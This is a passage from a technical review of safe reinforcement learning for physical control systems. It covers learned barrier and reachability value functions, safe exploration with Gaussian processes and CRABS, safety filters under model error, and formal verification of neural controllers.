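Tan and colleagues assume that every doomed state fails within some fixed number $H$ of steps, whatever the controller does. This leaves a gap between the optimal values $J^*$ of doomed and safe states. For any threshold $R$ in the gap, $h=J^*-R$ is a barrier function, because $h$ is negative on all doomed states, and the best action from a safe state leads to another state with $J^*=100$.

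A learned critic can be wrong by almost half the gap and still separate the two groups. The permitted error is 45 on a scale of 100 for $H=10$ (the paper prints 47, which does not match its formula), but only 0.33 for $H=500$. A slow system, such as a ship that cannot turn in time, would therefore need a discount factor much closer to 1. The decrease condition is stricter than the separation. With $R=50$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the values used in the experiments, the theorem requires an error below about 2.6. The bound must also hold at every state, which no sample can confirm.

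Tan and colleagues therefore measured validity, the share of sampled states at which $h$ meets the barrier conditions, and coverage, the share with $h\ge0$. They tested on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole for up to 500 steps. They also used each critic to correct a random policy, replacing any action whose predicted value was below $R$ with the action the critic scored highest.

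| Critic | Return of its own policy | Validity | Coverage | Return of the corrected random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 493 | 48% | 77% | 9.4 |
| Output limited to 0–100 | 500 | 75% | 48% | 21.3 |
| Trained towards 0 on forbidden states | 465 | 60% | 60% | 21.3 |

The plain network's own policy balanced the pole almost perfectly, but, as with the SABLAS ship, good behaviour did not mean a valid certificate: the critic met the barrier conditions at fewer than half the states. One reason is that episodes end when the system enters the forbidden set, so ordinary training never visits most of that set and leaves the critic's values there unconstrained. Combining both changes raised validity to about 100 per cent and gave the best corrected policy, but that policy still became unsafe in at least one of the 100 test episodes.

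Tan and colleagues also trained critics from fixed datasets for three simulated walking robots. Data from random policies worked best for two of the robots, probably because the filter then had to evaluate random actions. They acknowledge that learning without prior knowledge of the dynamics may require many safety violations, and that their validity score provides only statistical evidence.

### Recording the worst future margin

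Under Tan and colleagues' reward, every safe state has the same optimal value, whether it is one centimetre from a wall or ten metres. A different kind of value function keeps this information. Let $\ell(x)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is negative on forbidden states. For a policy $\pi$, define

$$h^\pi(x)=\inf_{t\ge0}\ell(x_t),$$

the worst margin on the trajectory from $x$. It is at least zero exactly where the policy stays safe forever. One step later the infimum covers one state fewer, so $h^\pi$ never falls along the policy's own trajectories. It therefore satisfies the decrease condition for every $\kappa$. This works for any policy, good or bad, though a bad one may have a very small safe set.

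Learning this function is harder than defining it. It satisfies $h(x)=\min\{\ell(x),h(x')\}$, but so does $h=-1000$ everywhere if no margin is that low. Building on a discounted formulation from Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discount into the learning problem. For a fixed policy the equation is

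$$h_\gamma(x)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x)+\gamma\min\{\ell(x),h_\gamma(x')\}.$$

Applying the right-hand side to two candidates shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. The equation therefore has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. Fisac and colleagues checked the results of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, against analytic and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Conventional solvers, which work on a grid, can handle about five.

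### The discount enlarges the certified set

The discount can be read as a probability $1-\gamma$ that the episode ends now, in which case the outcome depends only on the present margin $\ell(x)$. Distant failures therefore count for less. Since $\ell(x)$ is never smaller than the minimum, $h_\gamma$ is never smaller than the true $h^\pi$. The set $\{h_\gamma\ge0\}$ thus contains every safe state, but it can also contain unsafe ones.

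Suppose a robot has a margin of 1 until it hits a wall $n$ steps from now, when the margin drops to −0.1 and stays there. The true value is −0.1 from the start, while the discounted value is $1-1.1\gamma^n$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted value is positive for any crash at least 10 steps away, so the function labels a state as safe even though the robot will crash. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 makes the discounted value negative up to 95 steps before the crash.

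Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, also require the system to reach a target, which makes the error from discounting conservative. If the episode ends early, the run counts as a success only if the system is already in the target and has not failed. Discounting can therefore only shrink the certified set, which approaches the true set as $\gamma$ goes to 1. This guarantee applies to the exact solution of the discounted equation, not to a network's approximation of it.

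Other formulas keep the set exact for any discount. One is $h(x)=\min\{\ell(x),\gamma h(x')\}$, which multiplies a margin $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ and so preserves its sign. But the value is zero at every state from which the system stays safe forever, and only −0.013 for a crash 200 steps away in the example, so a critic would have to distinguish these two values. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discounted value for reaching a known base set safely. This value is positive wherever the policy has some chance of arriving, but it also shrinks towards zero as arrival takes longer. At a discount of 0.99, a certain arrival after 500 steps has a value of only 0.007.

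The choice is still disputed. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discount of Fisac and colleagues ad hoc, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes another update meant to preserve the reachable set.

### Training neural barriers from a policy's value

The certificate loss usually needs a set of states on which $h$ must be positive, and the engineer has to guess this set. If the guess is too large, no valid barrier exists, and if it is too small, the barrier is needlessly cautious. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) avoids the guess by using the worst-margin value, for which the policy's own runs determine the set.

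They record the starting state, the worst margin and the final state of each run, then fit a network to the recursive equation. They start with some discounting, which excludes the constant solutions, and reduce it to zero during training. It has to reach zero because, as they point out, the discounted function does not satisfy the barrier condition.

The finished barrier can serve as a safety filter for a different policy. In theory, the filtered system stays safe from at least every state where the original policy was safe. To test this, So and colleagues filtered a policy that would otherwise have flown a simulated F-16, with 16 state variables, into the ground. In the two-dimensional slice of states that they plotted, their filter kept the aircraft safe from a larger region than the alternatives did. They also flew two real drones that had to avoid a walking robot while staying within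 communication range of each other.

Training needs only runs of the system, but the filter uses the system's equations, and So and colleagues list the need for an accurate model as a limitation. They also say they cannot claim a safety guarantee without verifying the learned function.

### A humanoid robot

The largest test of such value functions in this report used already trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that one-step updates are too slow for such systems because each update carries information about a fall back only one step. Their method takes the worst margin over a random number $n$ of recorded steps, averaging 100. It also includes the critic's estimate at the last state with probability $0.99^n$, and otherwise ignores later steps.

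For the exact solution with unlimited runs, each update roughly halves the largest error, whereas one-step discounting at $\gamma=0.99$ guarantees a reduction of only 1 per cent. The method still errs towards calling states safe because it sometimes ignores the future. In the robot-and-wall example, it would miss crashes 50 or more steps away, compared with 10 or more under one-step discounting.

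Chen and colleagues pushed the robot or threw balls at it, and measured how often each value function labelled a state as safe when a fall or collision was coming:

| Task | Multi-step method | One-step discounting | Trained on complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.2% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 6.5% | 59.7% | 2.7% |
| Avoiding balls, simulated | 6.1% | 60.5% | 2.1% |
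| Flat ground, real robot | 20.3% | 45.2% | 19.9% |
| Avoiding balls, real robot | 30.5% | 72.2% | 23.2% |

An undiscounted one-step version did about as badly in simulation, so the discount was probably not the main reason for the poor one-step results. All versions trained for only 2,000 gradient steps, which favours methods that carry information back quickly.

The last column shows results from ordinary supervised learning on the worst margin in each complete run. Chen and colleagues consider this method impractical in general because complete runs may be unavailable. But they are easy to collect for a finished policy in a simulator, and the method missed the fewest failures in every row. On the real robot, even the best methods missed about a fifth of the states that led to a fall. That accuracy may be useful for warnings, but it is far too low for a certificate.

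### Certifying a finished policy or training both together

Freezing the policy keeps the certificate from going out of date. The engineer can then use any policy, however large, and needs only runs of the system. But if the policy is unstable or unsafe in some region, like the PPO policy that sometimes dropped the pole, no certificate can fix it. Joint training can change the policy to make it easier to certify, but the optimisation problem is harder.

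In the pendulum experiments of Long and colleagues, the jointly trained controller came with a proof, while the finished policies had a harder task and were checked only by sampling. The jointly trained controller's network had layers of only eight units, and its motor could produce about eight times the torque needed to hold the pole horizontal. The finished policies had a motor that could produce only a fifth of that holding torque, so they had to swing the pole back and forth before raising it upright.

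So et al. compute the value function of a fixed policy, use it as a filter, and then repeat the process with the filtered policy. In a simulation with two quadcopters and a moving obstacle, they started from a policy that ignored all constraints. After two rounds, the share of unsafe starting states was close to zero, 90 per cent lower than with the next best method.

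## Keeping an agent safe while it explores

Most of the methods so far could learn from failures because a crash in a simulator does no damage. A real machine can't explore that way, so it needs a certificate that shows which actions are safe to try. But computing a certificate for an unknown system requires data, and collecting that data requires trying actions.

Suppose that the motor in the earlier one-variable system, with velocity $1.5s+u$, limits $u$ to between −1.2 and 1.2. Beyond $s=0.8$ the drift is stronger than the motor, and the state keeps moving away from zero whatever the controller does. An agent that doesn't know the drift coefficient can't tell where this point lies. If the drift were $1.2s$, for example, it would lie at $s=1$. The agent could find the point by moving outwards until it can't return, but safe exploration has to avoid that failure. It could instead measure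 the drift at $s=0.3$, where 0.45 (from $1.5s$) is easy to tell from 0.36 (from $1.2s$), and calculate where the point lies. This is safe, but it works only if the drift follows the same law farther out.

Methods for safe exploration take the second route. They start from something that already works, such as a controller that stabilises a small region, a safe policy that earns little reward, or a rough model. They then use data from familiar states to justify a small step into unfamiliar ones. Each step relies on an assumption about how the familiar and unfamiliar states are connected.

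### A budget for harm, or a rule for every state

Much of safe reinforcement learning defines safety differently from a barrier function. In a constrained Markov decision process, each state has a cost $d(x)$ in addition to the usual reward, and the policy must keep the expected total cost of a run within a limit:

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t d(x_t)\Bigr]\le d_0 .$$

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) studied this problem on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching its destination and −1 for every move. Each visit to an obstacle adds 1 to a separate cost, and the standard limit on this cost is $d_0=5$.

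Suppose a shortcut crosses four obstacles on every run. Its total cost of 4 meets the limit, so the agent could hit 4,000 obstacles over 1,000 training episodes and still count as safe. Lavanakul and colleagues object to accumulated costs because they do not capture instantaneous failures such as collisions. A barrier function $h$ is negative on obstacles, so the first step onto one takes $h$ from at least zero to below zero and violates the condition $h(x')\ge(1-\kappa)h(x)$.

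The Lyapunov function of Chow and colleagues certifies the budget, not the avoidance of obstacles. Their $L(x)$ is an upper bound on the cost still to come. It is never negative, equals zero at the end of the run, starts at no more than $d_0$, and satisfies

$$\mathbb E[L(x')]\le L(x)-d(x).$$

On the shortcut, $L$ could start at 4 and fall by 1 at each of the four obstacles. It would never rise, even though the agent drives over all of them.

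$L$ turns a limit on whole runs into a condition at each state. The method starts from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. If the baseline's expected cost is 2 and its runs last 50 steps on average, the unused budget is 3, or 0.06 per step. At each state, the new policy may choose any mix of actions for which the expected value of $L$ at the next state is at most 0.06 higher than under the baseline's choice. The new policy then becomes the next baseline. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in this sequence stays within the limit if the algorithm is given the transition probabilities.

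When the dynamics are unknown, neural networks estimate the expected costs and run lengths, so the proof holds only approximately. In the grid experiments, once the neural-network versions found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe too. Methods with a Lagrange multiplier were more likely to exceed the limit during training. The follow-up, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), also places limits on expected costs.

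A stricter budget brings the two definitions closer together. If the first visit to a hazard has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, the expected total cost is the probability of ever reaching a hazard, as Chow and colleagues point out. A limit of 0.01 would still allow an average of ten accidents in 1,000 training episodes. If the limit $d_0$ is zero, $L$ is zero at the start, and the inequality makes both $L$ and the cost zero at every reachable state. Those states form a forward invariant set without hazards, which is what a barrier function certifies.

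### Growing a region with a Gaussian process

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) require the system to stay within a certified region of attraction while it learns. They model the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error bar, which widens with distance from the data.

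Let $\mu(x,u)$ be the predicted next state and $\sigma(x,u)$ its uncertainty. The key assumption is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true next state lies within $\beta\sigma$ of the prediction for all states and actions at once. If $L_V$ is the steepest slope of $V$, then $V$ at the next state is at most $V(\mu)+L_V\beta\sigma$. Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid of states and require

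$$V(\mu(x,u))+L_V\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u)<V(x)-L_\Delta\,\tau .$$

Here $\tau$ is the greatest distance from any state to the grid. The constant $L_\Delta=L_VL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_V$ limits how fast the change in $V$ can vary between grid states, where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy.

In the one-variable system, with a time step of 0.1 and the policy $u=-2s$, the state moves from 0.5 to 0.475, so $V=s^2$ falls from 0.25 to 0.2256. On the interval from −1 to 1, $L_V=2$. If $\beta=2$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the upper bound on the next value is 0.2656. This is above 0.25, so the state fails the test even though the prediction is exactly right. Once more data have reduced $\sigma$ to 0.002, the bound is 0.2336 and the state passes, with a margin of 0.0164 for the grid term.

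The algorithm alternates between certifying and measuring:

1. It improves the policy on the current model, with a penalty for breaking the test.
2. It finds the largest $c$ for which every grid state in $\{V\le c\}$ passes.
3. It looks for pairs of a state and an action, with the state inside this set, whose next state also lies inside it in the worst case.
4. It drives the system to the most uncertain of these pairs and tries the action. The certified policy then takes over again.
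5. It adds the measurement to the Gaussian process and returns to the first step.

An exploratory action may raise $V$ as long as the next state stays in the set, because the policy can bring the system back from anywhere in the set. With $c=0.25$, the action $u=1$ at $s=0.3$ moves the state to 0.445 and raises $V$ from 0.09 to 0.198. Even with $\sigma=0.01$, the upper bound on the next value of $V$ is 0.238, which is below $c$, so the algorithm may try this action.

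To get the first set, Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that stabilises a small region around the goal. This region also matters later, because the test, like the earlier proofs with a margin, cannot succeed close to the goal.

The test used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The prior model was linear, with too little mass and no friction, and the controller that was optimal for this model worked only near the upright position. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true region of attraction.

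The experiment fixed $\beta=2$ because Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical value too conservative. The theorem computes $\beta$ from the amount of data and a bound on the complexity of the model's error. The user has to know this bound, which plays the same role as a Lipschitz constant in the earlier proofs. With $\beta=2$, the decrease condition is likely to hold at each state separately, but not at all states together. For a single predicted variable, an interval of two standard deviations misses about 4.6 per cent of the time. On a grid of 10,000 states, that would be about 455 misses on average, although a miss breaks the decrease condition only if it is large enough and in the wrong direction. The theorem therefore does not cover the pendulum run, although its failure-free record is good empirical evidence for the method.

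Dimension is the bigger obstacle. In the one-variable example, $L_\Delta=8.9$, so the leftover margin of 0.0164 requires $\tau$ to be below about 0.0018. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all variables. With the same constants and the same margin everywhere, the grid sizes would be:

| State variables | Grid states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 544 |
| 2 | 1.2 million |
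| 4 | 22 trillion |

The check does not have to run in real time, because the system can keep using its last certified policy while it runs. For larger systems, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid, an idea that Hsieh and colleagues later developed with their triangles.

### Learning the barrier along with the policy

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) avoids the grid by searching directly for bad states. Its algorithm, CRABS, starts with a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, and aims for no violations during training. The system is deterministic and starts from a known state $x_0$.

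The barrier's formula takes care of two of the three conditions:

$$h(x)=1-\ln\bigl(1+e^{\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_0)}\bigr)-b(x).$$

Here $\varphi$ is a neural network, and $b$ is a hand-designed function that is close to zero on permitted states and above 1 on forbidden ones. At the start, $h=1-\ln2\approx0.31$, whatever the network's weights. On forbidden states, $b$ alone makes $h$ negative. However, the $b$ printed in the paper's appendix reaches 1 only when a variable exceeds its limit by 1 per cent, so $h$ could be positive on forbidden states closer to the limit than that.

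Training then only has to enforce the decrease condition. Luo and Ma use its weakest discrete-time form, which requires that if $h\ge0$ at one step, then $h\ge0$ at the next. They predict the next state with a learned model, which they want to be calibrated, meaning that it predicts a set of states that always contains the true next state. They approximate this set with the predictions of five neural networks trained on the same data from different random initializations, and require $h$ to be nonnegative at all five.

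To train $h$, the algorithm keeps 10,000 candidate states and uses a random search to move them towards states where the lowest $h$ among the five predictions is smallest. It then adjusts $h$ to correct violations at those states. This resembles a learner-verifier loop, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. An extra loss term penalises the new barrier wherever its value is below that of the previous one, which encourages the certified set to grow.

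During exploration, the agent draws 100 noisy versions of the policy's action and takes one for which $h$ is nonnegative at all five predicted states. (The printed pseudocode has a looser threshold, apparently by mistake.) If no action passes, the agent uses the certified policy's own action. The new data improve the models, which then agree on more states, so the barrier can certify a larger set.

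### Zero violations on four tasks

Luo and Ma designed their tasks so that high reward lies near the safety limit in three of the four.

| Task | State variables | Safety limit | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 2 | Pole angle within 1.5 radians | Keeping the pole upright |
| Tilt | 2 | Pole angle within 1.5 radians | Holding the pole at the largest angle the motor can balance |
| Move | 4 | Pole angle within 0.2 radians, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Moving the cart away from the centre |
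| Swing | 4 | Pole angle within 1.5 radians, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Large pole angles |

CRABS had no violations in four runs on each task. The baselines were SAC, CPO, and two methods that first train on offline data, RecoveryRL and SQRL. The earlier safe methods needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the simple pendulum, and there were hundreds of violations on these tasks. CRABS gave up some reward to stay safe. SAC earned the most on Move and Swing, though CRABS learned faster at the beginning and reached reasonable rewards on all four tasks. RecoveryRL and SQRL failed to learn Swing, and CPO learned slowly on every task.

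A version of CRABS with a handmade barrier earned little reward and had many safety violations, so learning the barrier clearly helps. However, CRABS needs a lot of computing time. One run on the Swing task took about 60 hours on a single GPU, including 33 hours to train the barrier.

The count of zero probably leaves out violations that occurred while preparing the safe initial policy. To obtain that policy, Luo and Ma trained SAC, which often breaks the limits on these tasks, for 100,000 steps and picked the first safe policy among its checkpoints. The comparison is still reasonably fair, because SAC and CPO also started from a safe policy, and RecoveryRL and SQRL received 40,000 recorded steps, some of them unsafe, whose violations were not counted. However, a physical robot would need a safe policy from another source.

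Four training runs without a violation are also weak evidence of safety. By the plain test, they show with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of a violation in a new run is below 53 per cent. Pooling all 16 runs, as if they came from a single task, lowers this bound to 17 per cent.

### When the learned models are overconfident

Everything in CRABS depends on the five models' predictions differing where they might be wrong. The models share the same data and architecture, so they can also make the same mistake.

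Suppose the one-variable system has a strong motor and must stay between −1 and 1. Its true next state is $1.15s+0.1u$, but all five models predict $1.1s+0.1u$. At $s=0.95$ with $u=-0.5$, they predict 0.995, so the agent takes the action. The real system moves to 1.0425 and breaks the limit. The fallback policy, $u=-1.2s$, does not help, because its certificate comes from the same models. They predict that it shrinks the state by 2 per cent per step, but the real state grows by 3 per cent. Starting from 0.9, the state passes 1 on the fourth step.

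Training can make this worse. The algorithm adjusts both the barrier and the policy to make the worst of the five models' predictions look safe, which favors states and actions where all five overestimate safety.

In this example, the error is visible long before the accident. At $s=0.5$ with $u=-0.5$, the models predict that the state stays at 0.5, but it moves to 0.525. An agent that compared each new state with its predictions could stop there and retrain. It would get no such warning if the dynamics changed only near the limit, as when a joint hits its stop.

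Luo and Ma call their calibration approach heuristic and claim no formal guarantee. They did not test the method with deliberately overconfident models. They chose small systems partly so that the difficulty of learning accurate models would not affect the comparison. In higher dimensions, they observed that the models were less accurate even on states similar to those in the training data.

### What a wrong model does to a safety filter

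A safety filter separates protection from learning. The agent proposes an action $u_{\text{des}}$, and the filter solves a small quadratic program:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\bigl(\hat f(x)+\hat g(x)u\bigr)\ge-\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\hat f+\hat gu$ is the nominal model, which is linear in the action. If the real dynamics are $f+gu$, the real rate of change of $h$ is

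$$\dot h=\nabla h\cdot(\hat f+\hat gu)+\underbrace{\nabla h\cdot(f-\hat f)}_{e_0(x)}+\underbrace{\nabla h\cdot(g-\hat g)}_{e_1(x)^\top}u .$$

The term $e_0$ is an error that does not depend on the action, and $e_1^\top u$ is one that grows with the action, for instance because the motor is weaker than the model assumes.

For the one-variable system, let $h=1-s^2$ and $\alpha(h)=2h$, and let the nominal model be $s+u$. At $s=0.8$, the constraint permits inputs up to −0.35 under the model, but only up to −0.75 under the real dynamics. If the agent proposes $u=0$, the filter changes it to −0.35, which is not low enough. At the edge, $s=1$, the filter applies $u=-1$, and the real state still moves outwards at a speed of 0.5. The model's value of $\dot h$ omits the term $e_0=-s^2$, which is −0.64 at $s=0.8$. Adding this term to the constraint gives the correct limit of −0.75.

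Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, learn $e_0$ and $e_1$ instead of the full dynamics. For a system with four state variables and one motor, they learn two numbers at each state instead of eight. They run the system, estimate $\dot h$ by finite differences, and fit two networks to the gap between this estimate and the model's value. They then build a new filter with the learned terms, blend it with the old one, and use the result to collect the next batch of data, giving the new filter more weight in each round. The finite differences introduce their usual errors, and the data must again include varied actions.

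Taylor and colleagues tested this on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot. In simulation, they changed the mass and electrical parameters by up to 15 per cent without giving the filter the new values. With the uncorrected filter, $h$ fell below zero twice. After ten rounds of learning, $h$ stayed positive in the run they show. On the physical robot, three runs were enough to remove a violation of the pitch-rate limit.

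These three runs used the uncorrected filter on the same speed profile that had led to the violation. The method thus learned from runs that broke the constraint, which is acceptable when the limit includes a safety margin but not when crossing it would be catastrophic. Taylor and colleagues also assume that a barrier function valid for the nominal model is valid for the real system. This assumption could fail if the real motor is much weaker than in the model, and then no correction of the filter would be enough.

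Some error remains after learning. If the corrected constraint is still off by up to $\epsilon$, the filter guarantees only $\dot h\ge-\kappa h-\epsilon$. The right-hand side is zero at $h=-\epsilon/\kappa$, so $h$ cannot fall below that level if it starts at or above zero. With $\kappa=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, $h$ can drop to −0.05, and the one-variable system stays within 1.025 instead of 1. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020) studies this effect. In its experiments on a physical Segway, $h$ stayed above the worst-case level computed from the remaining error, both with and without learning.

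### A biped on stepping stones

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Choi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to find the error terms for several constraints at once. The simulated robot, RABBIT, has two legs and five links and must place its foot on randomly spaced stones. Two barrier functions keep the swinging foot on course, a Lyapunov function keeps the gait stable, and two more constraints stop the standing foot from slipping or lifting off.

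The motors directly affect the foot's acceleration but not its position, so the filter has to constrain the second derivative of $h$. Only the second derivative depends on the unknown dynamics, so each constraint still has just one pair of error terms. The learning agent outputs all the terms together. It gets a higher reward the closer its estimates come to the measured derivatives, and a penalty when the robot falls. Since these measurements are available after each step, ordinary regression could also learn the error terms, and Choi and colleagues leave open which method works better.

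In the main test, the real robot had twice the mass and inertia of the nominal model. With the uncorrected filter, the robot missed a stone after an average of 5.6 steps over ten runs. After 133 training episodes, or about 75 minutes of computing, the robot with the corrected filter took all 20 steps on the stones without slipping. The corrected filter also worked for a robot of the original weight carrying an extra 43 to 72 kilograms, a kind of change not included in its training. The 43-kilogram minimum suggests that the correction had adapted to a heavy robot and did not suit a lightly loaded one.

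In a further experiment, the real robot had 0.7 times the model's mass. The uncorrected controller failed after one step, but learning still succeeded. At 0.5 times the mass, the uncorrected controller failed after 0.06 seconds, and learning failed too. The method needs walking data to correct the controller, but a robot that falls at once produces almost none. The training also included falls, so this approach suits a simulator better than a physical robot.

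### Filters that need no model

The correction terms still require a nominal model and a barrier function. Lavanakul and colleagues need neither, because their network outputs the constraint $a(x)^\top u\ge b(x)$ directly. A barrier function $h$ gives a constraint of the same form, with $a^\top=\nabla h\cdot g$ and $b=-\nabla h\cdot f-\alpha(h)$, so barrier-based filters are a special case.

The direct constraint can exist even where a certificate's gradient is useless. In one example, a model of a jet engine, the available value function and its gradient are both zero throughout the safe set, so the usual constraint reduces to $0\ge0$, which every action satisfies. The labels for the hyperplane require only the safe set, and the learned filter behaved much like one computed from the true labels at every state.

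When reinforcement learning trains the network instead, the system usually takes a random action that satisfies the proposed constraint, and occasionally one chosen without regard to it. The reward is positive if the next state is within the safety limit and zero or negative if it isn't. This teaches the network to rule out actions that lead to safety violations later.

In a cart-pole experiment, the cart had to stay within 0.5 of the centre while a separate policy learned one of three tasks. The filter trained on labels from a known safe set allowed no violations. The filter trained by reinforcement learning allowed far fewer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and in many cases none. Both filters worked on all three tasks without retraining. But the second filter had already spent 5 million simulated steps learning what is unsafe by breaking the limit. The method moves the danger from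 each new task to a single preparatory phase, which is a real gain if that phase can run in a good simulator.

The barrier function can also take the action as an input, as in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025). A function $q(x,u)$ can estimate how safe the system will be after taking action $u$, much as a critic estimates future reward. The filter then compares values of $q$ for different actions without predicting the next state. The drawbacks are an extra input dimension for every motor and errors for actions missing from the data.

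### Barriers from recorded data

If records of past operation exist, a designer can use them to train a barrier function before the agent takes its first step, but the function may be wrong in states the records don't cover. Suppose a careful operator has kept the one-variable system between −0.5 and 0.5. The forbidden states begin at 1, and beyond 0.8 the weak motor can no longer keep the system from reaching them. The recorded data doesn't show that the motor can recover from 0.6 but not from 0.9. A barrier function that stays positive up to 0.95 can therefore satisfy every condition on that data, and a filter based on it could let the agent pass 0.8.

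*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) addresses this by changing how the barrier is trained. The idea comes from Conservative Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the dataset. The resulting filter is meant to correct unfamiliar actions as well as unsafe ones. In the example, a fully conservative barrier would end near 0.5, which is safe but excludes the usable states between 0.5 and 0.8.

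Conservatism also cannot make up for missing information about actions, which was the weakness of the driving recordings that Yang and Sibai used. In other recent work, *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) constructs barriers from recorded demonstrations and reports better results than earlier offline methods, and *V-OCBF* (2025) uses a value function to guide the barrier.

A barrier learned this way cannot expand without new data. But if the recorded behaviour was safe, it could provide the initial region that Berkenkamp and colleagues assume, and exploration could then measure the drift between 0.5 and 0.8 a little at a time.

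## Formally verifying a trained controller

A policy can learn from runs of a system without the system's equations, but a proof about the trained policy requires them. The decrease condition compares $V$ at one state with $V$ at the next, and if nobody has visited a state, only a model can be used to compute the next one. The verifier, the program that attempts the proof, therefore takes both the trained policy and a model of the system as input. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for a run that breaks the requirement. Falsification can find bugs, but an unsuccessful search does not guarantee that the policy meets the requirement.

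### What the verifier receives

The verifier needs the policy network $\pi$, the certificate network $V$, the transition function $f$ and the region of states to cover. It chains them into one function of the state,

$$\Delta(x)=V\bigl(f(x,\pi(x))\bigr)-V(x),$$

and tries to show that $\Delta$ is negative throughout the region.

The certificate lets the verifier check single steps instead of whole runs, which would require a separate copy of the policy network for every time step. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied a spacecraft that took at least 50 steps on average to dock, and judged that even the best verifiers were unlikely to handle that many copies.

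Constraint solvers such as dReal search for a state that breaks the condition. Mandal and colleagues used Marabou, a solver specialised for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the solver has fixed which units are on, the network is linear and the condition is easy to check. The spacecraft's policy has 40 such units and its certificate has 60. Since the certificate appears twice in $\Delta$, the check involves 160 units and about $10^{48}$ on-off patterns. Marabou can rule out many patterns at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

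A mixed-integer program gives each unit a variable that is 0 or 1, and a general optimiser does the search. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, report that this scales better than constraint solving but requires piecewise-linear dynamics. For example, the sine in a pendulum's dynamics must be replaced by straight segments. If the segments enclose the sine from above and below, the proof still holds for the sine itself.

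The third approach, bound propagation, computes guaranteed limits on $\Delta$ over a whole piece of the region. In the one-variable system with velocity $1.5s+u$, the policy $u=-2s$ and a time step of 0.1, the next state is $1.15s+0.1u$. With $V=s^2$ and $s$ between 0.5 and 0.6, the first term lies between 0.575 and 0.69, and the second between −0.12 and −0.1, so the next state is at most 0.59 and its $V$ at most 0.348. The present $V$ could be as low as 0.25, so the upper bound on $\Delta$ is 0.098. Because this bound is positive, it doesn't prove that $V$ falls, although $V$ does fall at every state in the interval. The calculation combines the strongest drift, at $s=0.6$, with the weakest control, at $s=0.5$.

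Linear bounds avoid most of this error because they keep every quantity as a straight line in $s$. The next state is then exactly $0.95s$. With one line above the new $V$ and another below the old one, the result is

$$\Delta(s)\le 0.03175-0.10725\,s\le-0.022,$$

which proves the condition on the interval. Where a bound is still too loose, the verifier splits the piece and tries again, a procedure known as branch-and-bound. To cover the states from 0.1 to 1, plain intervals need 55 pieces and linear bounds need five.

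Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that does these calculations for many pieces at once on a graphics processor, and compared it with a mixed-integer program on the same trained networks. α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a pole on a cart, and 217 seconds instead of 1,935 for a planar aircraft. It was slightly slower on the pendulum, mostly because of its start-up time.

### From two state variables to eight

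In 2022, formal proofs for trained controllers covered very small systems. According to Yang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues' method handled only two state variables, and Chang and colleagues' method had errors and reproducibility problems on systems with more than two. A 2023 method based on mixed-integer programs handled the cart-pole system, which has four state variables.

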